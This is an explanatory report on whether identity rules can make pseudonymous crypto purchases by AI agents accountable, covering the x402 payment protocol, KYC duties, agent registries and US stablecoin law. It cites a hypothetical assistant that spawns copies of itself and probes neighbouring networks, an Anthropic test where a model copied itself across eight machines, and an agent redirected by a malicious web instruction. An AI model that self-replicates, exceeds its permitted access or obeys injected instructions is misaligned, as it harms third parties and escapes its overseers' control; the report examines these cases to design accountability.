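# Can identity requirements make anonymous purchases by AI agents accountable?

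## How an AI agent buys a service without giving a name

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including payments, without a person approving each one. Since 2025, such agents have been able to buy things online. A developer puts money in a crypto wallet, and the agent spends it on web data, computing power or a query to a more capable AI model. In this kind of trade, called agent-to-service commerce, the agent pays an online service directly, usually once per request. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

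Most of these payments are pseudonymous. The agent pays from a wallet address, a long string of characters that stays the same from one purchase to the next but that nobody has publicly tied to a legal name. Banks, by contrast, must find out who their customers are under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, a duty called know your customer (KYC). Several proposals would extend a similar duty to agents. The options range from a register of every agent and its owner, through checks only where money enters and leaves the crypto system, to no compulsory identification. Judging these options requires knowing how a purchase works and what each party to it can see.

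### One purchase, step by step

The most widely used system for these purchases is x402, a protocol (a published set of rules for messages between computers) that the US crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which the engineers building the web set aside in 1997 for small online payments, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and the code went unused for almost three decades.

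Before the first purchase, somebody has to fund the agent's wallet. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, likens this to an allowance. The money is typically USDC, a stablecoin, which is a crypto token with a fixed value. The US company Circle issues USDC and keeps it at one dollar. The agent needs nothing else. According to *x402*, a developers' guide from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, clients pay "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". An API key is a password that a service issues to a registered customer's software.

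The *x402 Specification v2* has a worked example in which the goods are market data and the price is one cent. With the order of events taken from Coinbase's *How it works*, the purchase runs like this:

1. The agent's software sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a quote: the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, the wallet address to pay, and a time limit of 60 seconds.
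3. The agent's software fills in an authorisation. It has six fields: the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, the earliest and latest moments at which the transfer may happen, and a random number that prevents a second use. The software signs all this with the wallet's private key and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks an agent's signed payment and submits it to the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the time window is open and that the terms match the quote. Then it simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.
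5. The server does the work, in this case fetching the data.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. One cent of USDC moves from the agent's address to the seller's.
7. The server delivers the data, along with a receipt that contains the transaction's identifier.

Fachler, in *x402 on Stellar*, puts the whole cycle at under five seconds on the Stellar blockchain, which Fachler's organisation promotes.

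No field in the quote or the authorisation holds a name. A seller could in principle demand a credential through an optional extension, but the core protocol requires none. The signature proves only that whoever controls the wallet's key approved the transfer of this amount to this address. The facilitator never holds the funds, and it cannot redirect the payment because changing the address or amount would invalidate the signature.

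The system is also easy to join. According to *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), anyone can build a client, a server or a facilitator. A seller can even deal with the blockchain directly, without a facilitator.

### Who learns what

The seller receives a wallet address, the content of the request and, as with any website visit, the sender's network address, which for an agent may well belong to a rented server in a data centre. If the same wallet comes back, the seller can recognise it but still has no name for the buyer. According to its announcement, version 2 of x402 builds on this with wallet-based access and sessions that a returning buyer can reuse.

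The seller also cannot tell whether anyone authorised the spending. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) links that gap to two refusals. Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, two weeks after its launch in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from its customers' accounts. Both cases involve ordinary shops and bank accounts rather than x402, but the same information is missing. Meta replied that every Muse purchase needs the user's approval, but Amazon cannot check this because the approval happens inside Muse.

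The facilitator can often work out what the agent bought, because the payment message may include the web address of the resource as well as the two wallet addresses and the amount. Its business relationship is with the seller, who connects to Coinbase's facilitator with a Coinbase API key, while the buyer is identified only by a wallet address. Coinbase checks addresses and declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk ones. In *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, Airre and Lijour regard facilitators as a natural place for such compliance work. But screening catches only addresses that somebody has already flagged, and anyone can create a new wallet for free.

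Circle, which issues USDC, has customer files on only some of the token's holders. Its *USDC Terms* distinguish users with an account at Circle Mint, where businesses buy and redeem USDC directly, from users who merely hold it. An agent's wallet will normally fall in the second group. Circle can nonetheless freeze whatever an address contains, without knowing who owns it, by blocking the address from sending or receiving its stablecoins. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* reports that Circle's terms do not require it to establish where a user's USDC came from.

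Anyone can read the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and the time on the public ledger, more or less permanently. The ledger doesn't record the web exchange. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks exactly like any other authorised transfer of USDC there. What the agent asked for and whether the seller delivered it would be recorded in the seller's own logs, if the seller keeps any.

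Pseudonymous payments can still be traceable. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined three wallets that had made about 27 million payments to themselves in total, and traced their first funding to wallets of two crypto exchanges, Binance and Gate. The researchers did not try to identify the people behind the three wallets, but an investigator with legal powers could ask the exchanges who they are.

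In an online card purchase, the merchant receives a card number, or a substitute for one, and usually a name and billing address that the buyer typed in. The bank that issued the card, not the merchant, verified its customer's identity before opening the account, and the merchant's own bank has checked the merchant. Except with some prepaid cards, someone with a court order can trace the payment to a named person through the records these firms keep. Cards also have chargebacks, in which the buyer's bank takes back a disputed payment. The basic x402 payment has no equivalent, so once it has settled, a refund depends on the seller's goodwill.

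### What "know your customer" consists of

To meet KYC requirements, a US bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number when an individual opens an account. It verifies these against documents or independent databases. It screens the customer against sanctions lists, and often against lists of politicians and others who pose a higher risk of corruption. It then keeps the records, commonly for at least five years after the relationship ends, so that investigators can request them. For a company, the bank must also look for the people who own or control it. The other AML duties depend on these records, because a bank can hardly spot a suspicious payment without some idea of what the customer normally does.

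The KYC duty applies to certain kinds of firm, mostly ones that hold or move other people's money, such as banks, brokers, money transmitters and casinos. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body whose standards most national laws follow, extended it to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), which are exchanges, custodians and similar crypto businesses. A company that sells weather data has no KYC duty, and neither does a person who uses a self-hosted wallet, one whose keys the user holds with no firm in between. It is less clear whether US law would impose the duty on a facilitator, which relays money without ever holding it.

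Sanctions law applies more widely, because it forbids almost everyone within a country's jurisdiction to deal with the people and entities on that country's lists. Circle's *Compliance requirements* therefore make developers who create wallets on its platform responsible for keeping those wallets from transacting with sanctioned addresses. Sanctions law prohibits certain dealings but does not require a seller of market data to ask each buyer for a passport.

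In the one-cent purchase of market data, the only firm with a clear duty to know the buyer may be the exchange where the developer acquired the USDC in an earlier, unrelated transaction.

### From a payment to someone who can answer for it

A name on file makes someone accountable only if the action can be traced to the agent that took it, the agent to its principal, and the principal can face a remedy or sanction, such as compensation, a fine or prosecution.

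An x402 purchase is easier to link to an agent than a cash purchase would be, because the signature ties the payment to a key. But the key doesn't reliably identify the agent. Several agents can share one key, one agent can use many, and a thief can copy a key without leaving a mark on the ledger. To establish which system acted, an investigator would need logs from whoever ran it. Some proposals therefore include provenance obligations, which are duties to record which model and software an agent runs on, who deployed it and who authorised its action.

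The protocol provides nothing that links an agent to its principal. People can declare in public registries that an agent's address is theirs, but Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, notes that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none. Signed purchase mandates and "know your agent" (KYA) checks are meant to provide this link, which would also be KYC's main role.

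The last step is to establish who is legally liable. If a malicious instruction on a web page redirects an agent's spending, the principal, the model's developer, the firm that hosted the agent or the seller could be liable, and Visa warns that courts may have no clear precedent for choosing among them. Even a principal whose identity is fully verified may not be liable, may live beyond the courts' reach or may have no money.

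Four kinds of harm are at issue, and they strain the links in different places.

Either the seller or the buyer can commit fraud. A seller can take the payment and deliver something worthless. A buyer can try to avoid paying, because in Coinbase's sequence the server does the work before the payment settles, a gap that Airre and Lijour also point out. Someone else can also hijack an agent and drain its wallet. The principal is then the victim, so identifying the principal achieves little.

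Sanctions evasion is the harm closest to what know-your-customer (KYC) rules were designed to prevent. A person on a sanctions list can fund a new wallet through an intermediary and have an agent buy computing power abroad. Because none of the addresses involved has been flagged, address screening lets the payment through. Stopping it would require knowing who is behind the wallet.

Some purchases enable crime, such as hosting for a phishing site or data on an intended victim. The payment is ordinary, and the harm comes from how the purchase is used. Third parties can also suffer losses without any criminal intent. For example, an agent with a badly specified task might rent servers and overload someone else's system with them. The injured party has no contract with anyone involved, and may not even have a wallet address from which to start tracing who was responsible.

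The price does not indicate the size of the harm in any of these cases. A stolen password can cost a cent, and controls that trigger on large sums will miss such payments. Hodge points out that controls that trigger on the number of payments will flag nearly everything, because agents pay so often.

### How much of this trade exists

TRM sells compliance tools, so it has an interest in the "agentic compliance" that Hodge's study calls for in its conclusion. But the study's main result goes against that interest because it implies a smaller market for such tools.

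The study, published in September 2026, began with all payments that known x402 facilitators had settled since May 2025 on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon. These totaled about $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce, about half the original total.

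The ledger does not show how much of that came from agents, because x402 does not require the payer to be an AI. A scheduled script of twenty lines can request, sign and pay in the same way, and it leaves an identical record. Hodge therefore set two tests based on behaviour. The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, a payer also had to keep up the pattern for months and either appear in a public agent registry or have paid more than one seller. Payers who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the screened commerce, or about $0.15 million over some sixteen months, while those who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5%, or about $1.9 million.

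The true share could be above 7.5% or below 0.6%. Both tests treat varied prices as a sign of an agent, on the theory that an agent shops around while a script pays one service repeatedly. Hodge concedes that many agents today may have a single purpose and also pay one service repeatedly, and both tests would class those as scripts. The strict test also excludes any agent that is new, or that works for one seller and has no registration. The tests could also overcount, since a script that buys from two sellers at changing prices for a few months passes both. Nobody has a set of payments known to come from agents to check the tests against.

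Whether a wallet counts as an agent can depend on such choices. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a seller of blockchain data, found an address on Base that had made a purchase every third of a second for 52 days. It made 13.2 million purchases from a single seller, at 183,820 different prices, all tiny. On price alone, the wallet looks like an agent by Hodge's permissive test, but the screen for bulk flows should remove it before the test is applied. Bitquery counts the wallet as an agent but concedes that a ledger does not record whether an AI controls it.

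The best independent check is an academic study by Ling and colleagues, who counted 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million on Base alone from September 2025 to June 2026. They examined whether the money ever reached an independent party, rather than whether the payer was an AI, which was Hodge's question. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds and traced where payments ended up. By number, 21% of settlements were fictitious because wallets paid themselves or money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets. These are not necessarily fake, since a platform that holds wallets for many real customers would produce the same pattern, but they cannot count as evidence of independent trade.

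The estimated value of genuine trade ranges from $0.19 million to $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments that demonstrably reached an identifiable service in Coinbase's public catalogue, while the upper figure includes all payments that could not be proved fictitious. The range is so wide because the ledger shows every transaction but not who controls each payment.

Ling and colleagues suggest that operators pay themselves millions of times because public rankings order services by number of transactions and facilitators cover the network fees. One operator funded 337 wallets, ran 31.6 million payments through them and got 98% of the money back, at a net cost of about $6,900. When the dominant facilitator introduced a fee per settlement in January 2026, volume fell sharply.

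Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis firm, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón. That count probably includes much of the same circular traffic as the academic figure for June, because the two are so close. Visa, in a study it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, counted $15.0 million in April 2026 after removing identified wash and test activity. Bitquery's total was much higher, at $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone, because it included every payment that used the same kind of signature, regardless of who relayed it. Nearly nine-tenths of that sum passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

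The trade that identity rules would govern is real but, for now, very small in money. The size and speed of individual payments may matter more to a regulator than their total value. Chainalysis found that over 87% of payments were below ten cents, and that about two-thirds of new wallets now start spending within an hour of receiving funds. Even a cheap identity check at each purchase would cost a firm more than the purchase is worth, and a review that takes a day would often come too late for the first purchases. To work at this scale, a check has to happen once, before the spending starts, and give the agent a credential it can show to every seller afterwards.

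## The case for registering every agent to a verified owner

A credential that an agent shows to every seller is only worth checking if it can be traced to a person or company. To ensure this, the most demanding proposals would require that person or company to prove their identity and register the agent in their name before it could buy or sell anything.

The argument for registration starts with the victim, who needs someone to sue. Suppose an agent's rented servers overload a clinic's system and take its bookings offline. The clinic can find the network addresses of the rented machines and, if the hosting company cooperates, a wallet address. But the agent may have stopped running minutes after the damage, and whoever started it may live in another country. Without a defendant, a court can't decide whether anyone was careless or what the clinic should receive.

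*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented example, set in 2030, to show how quickly the trail from an AI agent's actions to a responsible person can end. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been connecting through a defence contractor's equipment. The small agents no longer exist. According to the logs, a copy of the assistant approved the route, but nobody admits to running that copy.

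Anyone who deploys an agent risks liability for what it does, so Arbel and colleagues expect users and developers to prefer, other things being equal, that its actions be hard to trace. Fraudsters have long hidden behind shell companies and stolen identities, but those take some effort, whereas anyone can start another copy of a model in seconds. An investigation that begins after the harm therefore favours the person hiding. Registration would identify the owner beforehand, when the owner still wants something and has a reason to cooperate.

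### What counts as one agent

It is hard to say what a single entry in a register of AI agents should stand for. A register of people can rely on each person having one body, but Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why AI systems are harder to count.

Copies that an agent starts for a task may work as one unit or pursue separate ends. Agents built on different companies' models can cooperate so closely that the boundary between them means little. An agent can also keep its name and memory while its developer replaces the underlying model. Agents may last for seconds or years. A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and conversation so far, and nothing determines which of two copies is the original. Outsiders cannot resolve these questions by inspecting an agent, because nobody can reliably read its goals from its model, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

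A register meant to hold someone answerable for a purchase needs only what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human. They compare it to know-your-customer (KYC) checks. "Thick" identity would sort AI systems into separate agents with stable goals, so that the law could penalize the agent itself. They want both, because an owner who chose and instructed an agent carefully may still have been unable to foresee or prevent what it did.

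### A company for AI agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a legal entity instead of the agents. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Arbel and colleagues regard the legal step as modest because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software.

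An A-corp would work like this:

1. A person forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. As with land, a change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives a managing AI the A-corp's master key. Whoever holds that key can spend the A-corp's money and sign its contracts.
3. The manager issues narrower permissions to other agents. One may only read network settings, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
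4. When an agent wants to buy something, the seller checks its signature and permissions against a national registry, much as a web browser checks a site's security certificate.
5. Each signed action leaves a record. An investigator can follow it from the agent's permission to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

Arbel and colleagues expect the registry check to take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, a delay that would be tolerable even in the one-cent purchase of market data. Verifying owners and getting millions of small sellers to connect to the registry would be larger burdens.

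Every action taken under an A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not use this defense for an agent, because the agent would have no separate legal identity that a court could hold responsible instead.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owner, who would normally lose no more than their stake in the A-corp. Courts could hold the owner liable for more if the owner had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with personal funds or used it to conceal fraud. Limited liability would not protect an owner who directly ordered the wrongdoing.

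This is a weak point if the aim is to compensate victims. An agent that buys data for cents may need only a few dollars, and the proposal sets no minimum capital. The clinic might trace the A-corp and its owner in an afternoon, then spend years arguing that the owner should pay from personal funds. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Another remedy is to require a bond. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that requires deployers to post one at the highest level of registration.

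### Duties for the buyer and the seller

Some sellers would ask for A-corp credentials even if no law required them, particularly when a lot of money is at stake. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its credentials. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. Some sellers trade in illegal goods or launder money, and want their customers to be anonymous. Others would rather not know who their customers are, because checking costs money and drives away business.

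They therefore propose requiring anyone whose agent takes economically significant actions to run it through a registered A-corp and have it present credentials. Businesses and platforms that deal with agents would have to verify them. A human shopping in person or online would face no new check.

The suggested penalties also apply to both buyers and sellers. A seller who failed to verify an agent could share liability for the harm it caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting forged credentials could bring civil or criminal penalties. Shared liability is probably the most powerful penalty, because it would give a seller of one-cent data a reason to care what its customers do next. It might also lead a cautious seller to stop serving agents altogether.

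The seller would not necessarily learn the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card, which a shop can accept while the issuing bank keeps the cardholder's identity private until a legal order requires disclosure. But they also want ownership on a public record, and they do not explain how a name in a public registry could be kept from the seller.

A lighter version would apply the duties only to high-risk domains. Arbel and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure; activities, such as driving, in which accidents with strangers are inevitable; and industries where one side knows much more than the other. This would spare most small purchases but leave gaps. Renting a server is not on the list, for example, although a rented server damaged the clinic.

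Agents also cross borders more easily than companies do. An A-corp from Delaware might trade in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise each other's registrations that meet minimum standards, as they already do for companies. They expect that large jurisdictions can act alone until then, because owners everywhere want access to American customers and computing power. This is plausible for agents that rent from large cloud companies, but less so for x402 sellers, who can operate from anywhere and join without permission.

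### Refusing unregistered agents

In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues described in November 2026, any organisation can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as a bank refuses customers it cannot identify. This first step needs no new law, and the organisation can take it before its trading partners adopt the system. Each refusal gives those partners another reason to register.

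An AULA entry ties an agent to an identified person or company and to a mandate that software can read. Before the agent acts, a program that Blycha and colleagues call the "legal interlock" compares the proposed action with the mandate. It can allow the action, block it or refer it to a responsible person. The public could look up an agent but not see its owner's name, which the registrar would hold and disclose when the law provides for it.

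The system addresses two ways in which responsibility can disappear. First, a known owner may deny having foreseen what the agent did. A mandate written beforehand makes that denial harder to maintain against anyone who dealt with the agent under it. It helps the clinic less, because what a reasonable owner would have foreseen does not depend on what this owner wrote down. Blycha and colleagues leave the question of liability to third parties like the clinic for further work. Second, nobody may be able to find an owner, because the deployer has died, dissolved or never had a legal identity. Such an agent could not register, so participating organisations would turn it away.

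Refusing unknown agents has the limits that Arbel and colleagues identify in any voluntary scheme. A bank can afford to turn them away, but a small data seller that does so loses a sale to a competitor that doesn't ask for identification. Blycha and colleagues therefore also want governments to make registration a condition of economic activity, as it is for companies, cars on public roads and ships on international voyages. Both proposals end with a legal requirement.

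There is no evidence yet that either would reduce harm. A supercomputing facility is running simulations that compare AULA with existing controls, but it has not published results. Blycha and colleagues expect the benefit to rise with the share of agents registered, so early adopters would gain little if most of the market did not join. The Australian company Nooriam developed AULA's two protocols and currently maintains them. A government that adopted AULA would depend on Nooriam for specifications and certification.

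### Know your agent

Registration establishes who the owner is. KYA checks cover more than that. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides KYA into five checks, which apply to a purchase of data as follows:

| Check | Question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and who ultimately stands behind it? | A lasting identifier, the operator and the legal principal |
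| Capability | What can the agent technically do? | Its model or software version, tools, test results and operating limits |
| Authority | What may it do for this principal? | The mandate, spending limits, approved sellers and a way to withdraw permission |
| Provenance | How did this purchase come about? | The instruction, data sources, tool calls, model version, payment and delivery receipt |
| Recourse | How can someone stop, dispute or remedy the action? | A responsible human, a pause control and a dispute procedure or insurance |

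A bank's KYC file would answer only the second half of the first question. Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. An agent may be able to sign any transaction its wallet allows but have permission to buy only weather data. Software close to the wallet can enforce simple limits, such as a price cap or a list of approved sellers. It is harder to judge whether a permitted purchase makes sense for the task, and Gong would send doubtful cases to a human.

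Provenance obligations would turn the fourth check into a legal duty to keep records. In Gong's example, an agent that monitors financial risk notices that an asset pledged as collateral has become volatile. It requests a price feed, confirms that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is below its cap, pays in stablecoins and attaches the signed delivery receipt to its risk report. The blockchain records only the payment. To explain the payment, an auditor would also need the original instruction, the version of the policy in force, the quote, the receipt and any decision to involve a human. Gong proposes keeping these together in an "evidence envelope", which the firm could hold privately and open to auditors or supervisors, but no common standard for such a record exists.

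These records would help the clinic most if it could trust them, but the operator normally keeps the agent's logs and may be the person the clinic wants to sue. Cryptographically linking each log entry to the one before reveals later alterations, but not actions that were never logged, which, as Blycha and colleagues point out, leave no gap in the chain. They propose routing everything the agent does through a control point that records each action before letting it proceed. Without one, a provenance obligation would depend largely on the operator's honesty.

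### One purchase with a mandate and an identity token

Two existing protocols supply parts of this. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let a principal sign what an agent may buy. KYAPay, from the US start-up Skyfire, combines information about an agent's identity with permission to charge for a purchase. They are separate systems, and a seller can use either one alone. Suppose that a research firm's agent uses both to buy a $40 set of company filings:

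1. The firm opens an account with Skyfire, which verifies the firm and links the agent to it.
2. The firm signs an instruction that lets the agent buy company filings for up to $50. It does this in advance because nobody will approve the individual purchase.
3. The agent finds a suitable dataset, and the seller states the contents and the price.
4. The agent presents two AP2 mandates. The Checkout Mandate is evidence of what the firm authorised the agent to buy, and the Payment Mandate is evidence that the firm authorised the payment.
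5. The agent obtains a KYAPay token for this seller. The token identifies the agent and its principal, states how much the seller may charge and expires after a set time. Skyfire signs it.
6. The seller checks the signatures, confirms that the purchase is within the limits, delivers the data and charges the token.

The seller now has evidence of who is buying and what the principal allowed, which the basic x402 purchase does not provide. If the firm later denies that it wanted the filings, the seller can produce the signed mandate.

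But the mandate ends with the purchase. Blycha and colleagues object that AP2 leaves the agent unregistered, so it has no lasting identity for a merchant to recognise and no legal status to check. They add that AP2 leaves losses from mistaken or disputed purchases to the card networks' rules and the parties' own contracts. KYAPay fills part of the gap, but the seller has to trust the issuer's checks, and a private issuer can vouch only for its own customers. Neither protocol can detect a thief using the credentials, or a verified owner who is a straw principal, a real person who lends their name to an agent that someone else controls.

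### What banks and card networks are running

The card networks have made similar live payments, but only on the scale of a trial. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in which an agent pays with a substitute card number that only that agent can use. The bank that issued the card has already verified the cardholder, so the networks can link an agent to a person without a new register. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, and Skyfire demonstrated a purchase that combined KYAPay with Visa's system.

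Announcements of support are much more common. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch. That shows interest in a common standard, but a company can endorse a protocol long before its customers can use it.

Banks have so far concentrated on keeping unknown agents out and controlling their own. JPMorgan Chase's ban on outside agents is not unique, according to Blycha and colleagues. JPMorgan Chase and Citi are also among more than 100 organisations reported to be working with a safety platform that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in September 2026. The platform confines a company's agents to approved files and connections, but it does not help a merchant identify the owner of an agent trying to buy something.

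Companies can already register their agents internally. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID requires each agent to have a human sponsor and logs its actions under the agent's own identity. According to Blycha and colleagues, these records stay within the company's account, so outside sellers cannot consult them, and sponsoring an agent does not make a person legally liable.

The public registers of agents on blockchains are voluntary and unverified, and Gong cites research that found many entries are placeholders with no active agent behind them. These registers provide little evidence of how a compulsory one would perform, but they show that a long list of agents is easy to produce and may be of little use. Governments have not built a compulsory register of all agents. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them, which leaves out most agents, and Blycha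 and colleagues found no national digital identity system that covers agents.

### Agents that split, merge and change models

One objection, suggested by the six counting problems, is that an agent may have become twelve agents or moved to another model by the time a registrar has recorded it. Proponents reply that the register doesn't have to follow these changes. An A-corp keeps its owner and keys when the AI systems inside it change, so replacing a model doesn't affect the owner's entry. If the A-corp's manager starts twelve copies of an agent, each copy needs a permission from the A-corp to act for it, and a seller can check that permission without deciding whether the copies are one agent or twelve.

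This is a good answer for thin identity, but for thick identity Arbel and colleagues rely on a prediction about incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared its master key with an AI with different goals would risk losing them, so it should give broad powers only to systems it trusts. They imagine one copy of an assistant trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another trying to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy controls the money, and might let the other copy research airport transfers before trusting it with a budget. They expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money, leaving those whose AI systems work towards common goals.

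That is how economists often explain the survival of well-run firms, but nobody has tested it on A-corps. It also assumes that an AI can't get resources elsewhere. If the AI can run on stolen computing power or on a machine whose owner ignores the rules, losing the A-corp's money may not stop it.

AULA gives each copy of an agent its own entry beneath the agent that created it. A copy cannot receive more authority than its creator has, and the creator's control software does not pass on transactions for an unregistered copy. The same rules apply to copies of copies, so the chain leads back to one responsible person, however many copies there are.

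These controls work only on registered agents. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. They concede that registration would not prevent such copying, but it would be meant to stop the copies from buying computing power or selling their work to anyone who checks credentials. They conclude that registration should begin before unregistered agents become widespread, because the protection weakens as more of the market operates outside it.

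An owner could also exploit the system by forming a new A-corp for every agent and abandoning each one when it got into trouble. Arbel and colleagues answer that the cost of registration and capital would discourage this. But a student whose agent spends three dollars a month on weather data would have to pay that cost too. A fee the student could afford would hardly deter a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from each abandoned company.

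## The case for checking identity only where money enters and leaves

The student whose agent buys three dollars' worth of weather data a month has probably already shown identification to the crypto exchange that sold the USDC. A lighter approach would rely on that check instead of creating a register. Whoever funds an agent's wallet usually buys the USDC from an exchange by bank transfer or card. A seller who wants dollars must sell the USDC to an exchange or redeem it with the issuer. The banks, exchanges and issuers at these two points already keep customer records, answer to regulators and comply with court orders.

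One identity check also covers many purchases. At the average x402 payment of about 26 cents, a $50 deposit pays for roughly 190 purchases, and none of the sellers has to ask who the buyer is. No one has to decide what counts as one agent either, because if an agent starts twelve copies, each with its own wallet, all twelve wallets still need money, and the ledger shows where it came from.

Cash already works much like this. A bank knows who withdrew the notes, but the shop that takes them usually doesn't know who the customer is.

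### From a wallet address to a name

The clinic that lost its booking system to an agent's rented servers could search for a defendant like this:

1. The hosting company discloses the wallet address that paid for the servers.
2. A blockchain-analysis firm follows the ledger backwards from that wallet to the addresses that funded it.
3. The trail reaches an address that belongs to an exchange.
4. The clinic sues a defendant whose name it doesn't yet know, which US courts allow, and asks the judge to order the exchange to disclose its customer. If the damage was a crime, the police can demand the same records.
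5. The exchange hands over the customer's name and address, and details of the bank account that paid for the USDC.

Ling and colleagues got as far as the third step with the three wallets they traced to Binance and Gate.

The trace ends with the name of whoever funded the wallet, who may not be the agent's principal. If a platform funds wallets for thousands of customers, the clinic also needs the platform's records. The exchange's customer might also be a company. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers AML rules, has stopped requiring US companies to report who owns them. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn that change. Unless they win, an investigator who finds only a company name has one fewer place to look for the person behind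 it.

Some money never passes through an exchange. An agent that sells translations for USDC can spend its earnings on computing power, and the seller of that computing power can spend the USDC again. For now there is little to buy this way, so most sellers eventually need dollars. If agents could buy most of what they need from one another, fewer of them would face identity checks where money enters and leaves.

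### What the GENIUS Act requires of issuers

The GENIUS Act of July 2025, the main US law on stablecoins, strengthens one of these checkpoints. It requires a licensed issuer to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar token and to redeem tokens at face value. It also makes the issuer a financial institution under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML statute, and requires it to run a customer identification program, the part of KYC that establishes who is opening an account.

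Most of this is not yet in force. In written testimony to Congress, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Circle president Tarbert (2026) says the rules will take effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. Until then, US stablecoin issuers come under the older, looser rules for money transmitters, businesses that move money for others.

In June 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed how the identification duty should work. Before opening an account, an issuer would collect the same four details a bank does. A company would give its date of formation instead of a date of birth, and a post office box would not be accepted as an address. According to FinCEN's fact sheet *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements*, the issuer would verify these details within a reasonable time after opening the account. It would also need rules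 for closing accounts when it cannot verify the customer's identity. It could rely on checks that another federally regulated institution has made.

These requirements apply only when someone has an account with the issuer. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) defines an account as a "formal relationship" between issuer and customer for financial services. Buying tokens from the issuer or redeeming them with it can create an account, as can having the issuer hold a customer's tokens or private keys. A developer who leaves an agent's keys with an issuer might therefore need to show identification. Owning the issuer's stablecoin does not by itself create an account.

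### Why a smart contract creates no account

USDC exists as entries in Circle's smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it an instruction. The contract lists addresses and how much USDC each one holds. When an agent pays one cent for market data, the contract subtracts a cent from the agent's entry and adds it to the seller's. Because Circle controls the program, every holder of USDC technically deals with Circle whenever they spend it, but nobody at Circle reviews the payment.

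The agencies propose to disregard that kind of contact. Their legal reason is that the GENIUS Act refers to account holders "with" the issuer, and that the identification rules for banks and brokers also apply only where a formal relationship exists. They add that an instruction to a smart contract contains none of the information an issuer would need to verify a person. They also argue that identifying everyone who ever receives a token would be "nearly impossible" and might cripple the industry.

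That last argument is more about the drawbacks of restricting transfers than about technical limits. A smart contract can refuse any address that is not on an approved list, and some tokenised investment funds already restrict transfers this way. Circle could in principle do the same with USDC, but every holder would then need approval before receiving any, and USDC would lose the open access that lets an agent pay a seller it has never dealt with.

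The agencies call dealings with the issuer the primary market and everything else the secondary market. Their examples of secondary-market activity include a person paying a vendor for goods from a self-hosted wallet. The usual x402 purchase is the same kind of transaction, with an agent buying data, and the proposed checks would not apply to either the buyer or the seller.

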